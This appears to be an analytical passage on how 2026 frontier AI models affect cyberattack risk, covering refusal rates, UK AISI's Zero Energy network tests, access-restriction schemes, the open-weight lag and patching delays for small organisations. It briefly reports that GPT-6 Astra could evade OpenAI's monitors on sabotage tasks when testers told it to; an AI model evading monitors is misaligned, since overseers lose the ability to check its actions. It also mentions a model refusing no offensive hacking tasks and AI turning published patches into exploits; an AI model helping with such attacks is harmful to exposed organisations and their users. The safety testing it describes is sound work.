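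In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also has separate systems that look for misuse, and it makes the model more cautious with users the company considers high-risk. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors on sabotage tasks when testers told it to.

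### Who becomes vulnerable first

OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns attacks on hardened targets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested such attacks using Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong security controls and no deliberate way in.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

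| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI considers these results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. However, AISI had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so a criminal with the public version would find it harder to attack a real company.

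Poorly defended organisations became vulnerable much earlier. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, according to gentic.news, with 2 successes in 10 attempts against 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview. (Anterola and colleagues give 6 in 10 for Mythos Preview, perhaps from a different set of attempts.)

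*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 94% on Irregular's network attack exercises, though it could not solve Zero Energy. Astra scored 100%. Irregular thought Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

OpenAI rated Sol High, one level below Critical, so it introduced its strongest safeguards only when well-defended networks were in danger. By then, a less restricted model could already do much of what it takes to attack a small firm. Those safeguards also protect small firms from Astra, but not from Sol or other older models that remain available.

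The falling cost of an attack also matters more for small victims, because large ones such as banks were already worth attacking. Suppose a human team charges $20,000 to break into a network. Criminals would lose money by attacking a dental practice that could pay a ransom of only $5,000. If a model can do the job for $168, they would make nearly $5,000 from the same practice, provided they can get around the safeguards.

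### Vetting users or weakening the model

Developers tried different ways of keeping hacking ability from criminals:

| Release | Who got the full hacking ability | What everyone else got |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | About 50 partners, then about 200 | Nothing |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Glasswing partners, through Mythos | Fable, which blocks hacking requests |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | A few testers, then Daybreak Blue | The same model with stricter refusals and monitoring |
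| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Nobody | A model trained without cyberattack material |

Anthropic kept the split between Fable and Mythos for the 5.2 versions in November. Taking applications for Mythos lets in far more defenders than a list of partners with 100 million people at stake. But an organisation has to know the programme exists, apply and then use the model, which again favours those with security staff.

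Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, planned to publish the model's weights, so it could not vet users. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%, and a drop of that size probably stops few criminals. Weakening the model still helps every potential victim, including people who have never heard of it, but it also makes the model slightly less useful to defenders.

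Some developers of open-weight models have done even less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that evaluators gave it.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricted access helps defenders only until criminals get a comparable model. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had come close enough to make the debate over access pointless. Four days earlier, the cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

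Measurements suggest a short but useful delay before open-weight models match closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it at 6 to 7 months on 16 October. The best open model, GLM-5.3, was then about as good at hacking as the best closed models of mid-March to mid-April. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the head start it gave its partners was running out by the autumn. If the gap stays the same, criminals could download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra by March or April 2027.

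Whether six or seven months is enough depends on how quickly people install patches. Anthropic's figures cover how fast developers write them, but there seem to be no published figures for how fast different sectors and countries install the patches that came out of Glasswing.

Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw on its first day. Anthropic takes 30 days to check and report it, and the software's developer takes 14 days to write a fix. On day 195, an open-weight model that can find the same flaw is released.

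| Organisation | Days to install the repair | Days exposed if criminals wait for the open model | Days exposed if criminals learn of the flaw from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Town council | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rural clinic | 400 | 249 | 400 |

In the third column, the bank and the council are safe because they install the repair before the open model is released. The clinic doesn't install it until day 444, so it is exposed for the 249 days before that.

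The last column is probably more realistic for some software, because criminals can study a published repair to work out what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals who can do this don't need a model that can find the original flaw. A repair then still protects people who install it immediately, but it puts slower users in more danger than when nobody knew about the flaw.

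KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. A bank can perhaps do this, but a clinic whose only computer technician visits once a week cannot unless its supplier installs the patches for it.

### The attacks of October and November

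The repairs themselves caused disruption. On 21 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technology had found the flaws. *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift* (Palmer, 2026) reports that about 70% of websites use PHP, many of them on old technology.

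Much of this disruption was a precaution. In Britain, 32 central government services, several local councils and the BBC went offline because of the flaws, and Blakeley traces many of the autumn's incidents to botched repairs of flaws that AI had revealed. People who needed those services lost them for a while even if no criminal attacked. An expected-harm estimate should weigh these losses against the much larger harm that the repairs may have prevented.

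Several real attacks followed, but the evidence that AI played a part is thin:

| Target | What happened | Evidence that attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Department for Work and Pensions | Online benefit and pension services went down | Ministers cite the attack's speed and nature |
| Canadian government | An attack on government networks | The government's statement |
| European Commission | A security breach | Attackers reportedly used Artex, an AI hacking tool |
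| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Thieves took $6.3 billion | None given |
| Fridges and freezers across Europe | Supermarkets lost millions in spoiled food | None given |

Blakeley also lists the US Air Force and the CIA among the targets. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, treats October's incidents as a sign that AI has given attackers an edge. Britain and Canada both blame AI, but neither has published its evidence, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that his government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack, but his office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI had been used. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham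 did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

Newspapers report a breach at the CIA but rarely one at a dental practice, so the fact that most targets on this list are large, rich organisations is weak evidence that the poorly defended escaped. An attack may also harm the people who rely on the target more than the target itself. The Department for Work and Pensions spends more than any other British department, but the people it serves include pensioners, disabled people and families on low incomes. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026) reports that the outage had locked claimants out for a fourth day and that nobody could make a new claim online. Existing payments continued, so the people who suffered most were probably those who had just lost a job or become too ill to work. Their losses would be hard to find in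 a count of deaths or stolen money.

Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first to get Mythos Preview, yet a British government department's systems still went down. The cause is not yet public, so it would be unfair to say that early access failed. But the government had admitted in January that it could not meet its target of securing all public bodies against known flaws by 2030, and a model that finds new flaws does little for an organisation that hasn't fixed those.

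The NCSC's evidence supports the same conclusion. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. This weakens the case for Glasswing as protection for the worst defended, because its partners mainly look for previously unknown flaws. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Restricting Mythos Preview would not have stopped them from using open-weight models, although stricter customer checks might have hindered the resellers.

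A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't necessarily mean more attacks overall, since criminals may be using AI for crimes they would have committed anyway. As of 3 November, the NCSC's experts had seen a surge in newly found flaws but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency still expected an unprecedented rise in incidents.

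### Data that would show who benefited

Data on who installed the repairs, and when, would be the most direct evidence. Researchers can often tell over the internet which version of a program a server runs. For each serious flaw that Glasswing partners repaired, researchers could measure how many hospitals, councils, small firms and banks in each country had installed the repair after a week, a month and six months. If 90% of banks and 85% of clinics had installed it before open-weight models caught up, the clinics would have benefited from early access through their suppliers. If only 30% of clinics had, most would have gained little from the head start.

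Reports on successful attacks would show whether Glasswing addressed the right weaknesses, provided investigators recorded how the attackers got in, whether a patch existed and how long it had been available. A wider search for flaws might have helped a victim attacked through a previously unknown one. A victim that had left a two-year-old patch uninstalled needed a technician to install it. Neither measure would have helped a victim that was tricked into giving out a password over the phone.

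Researchers should also check whether criminals switched from attacking protected organisations to attacking unprotected ones. They could count attacks before and after April on users of software that Glasswing partners had repaired, and on users of similar software outside the programme. If attacks fell in the first group and rose in the second, that would suggest some of the harm had only moved. If they fell in both, that would support Anthropic's claim that the benefits spread.

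Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the countries, sectors and sizes of the organisations in their access programmes, along with how many applicants they turned away and why. They could do this without naming partners or revealing unrepaired flaws. Glasswing's estimate of 100 million people per partner would be more useful if Anthropic separated people whose software updates automatically from those who depend on someone else to install the repair.
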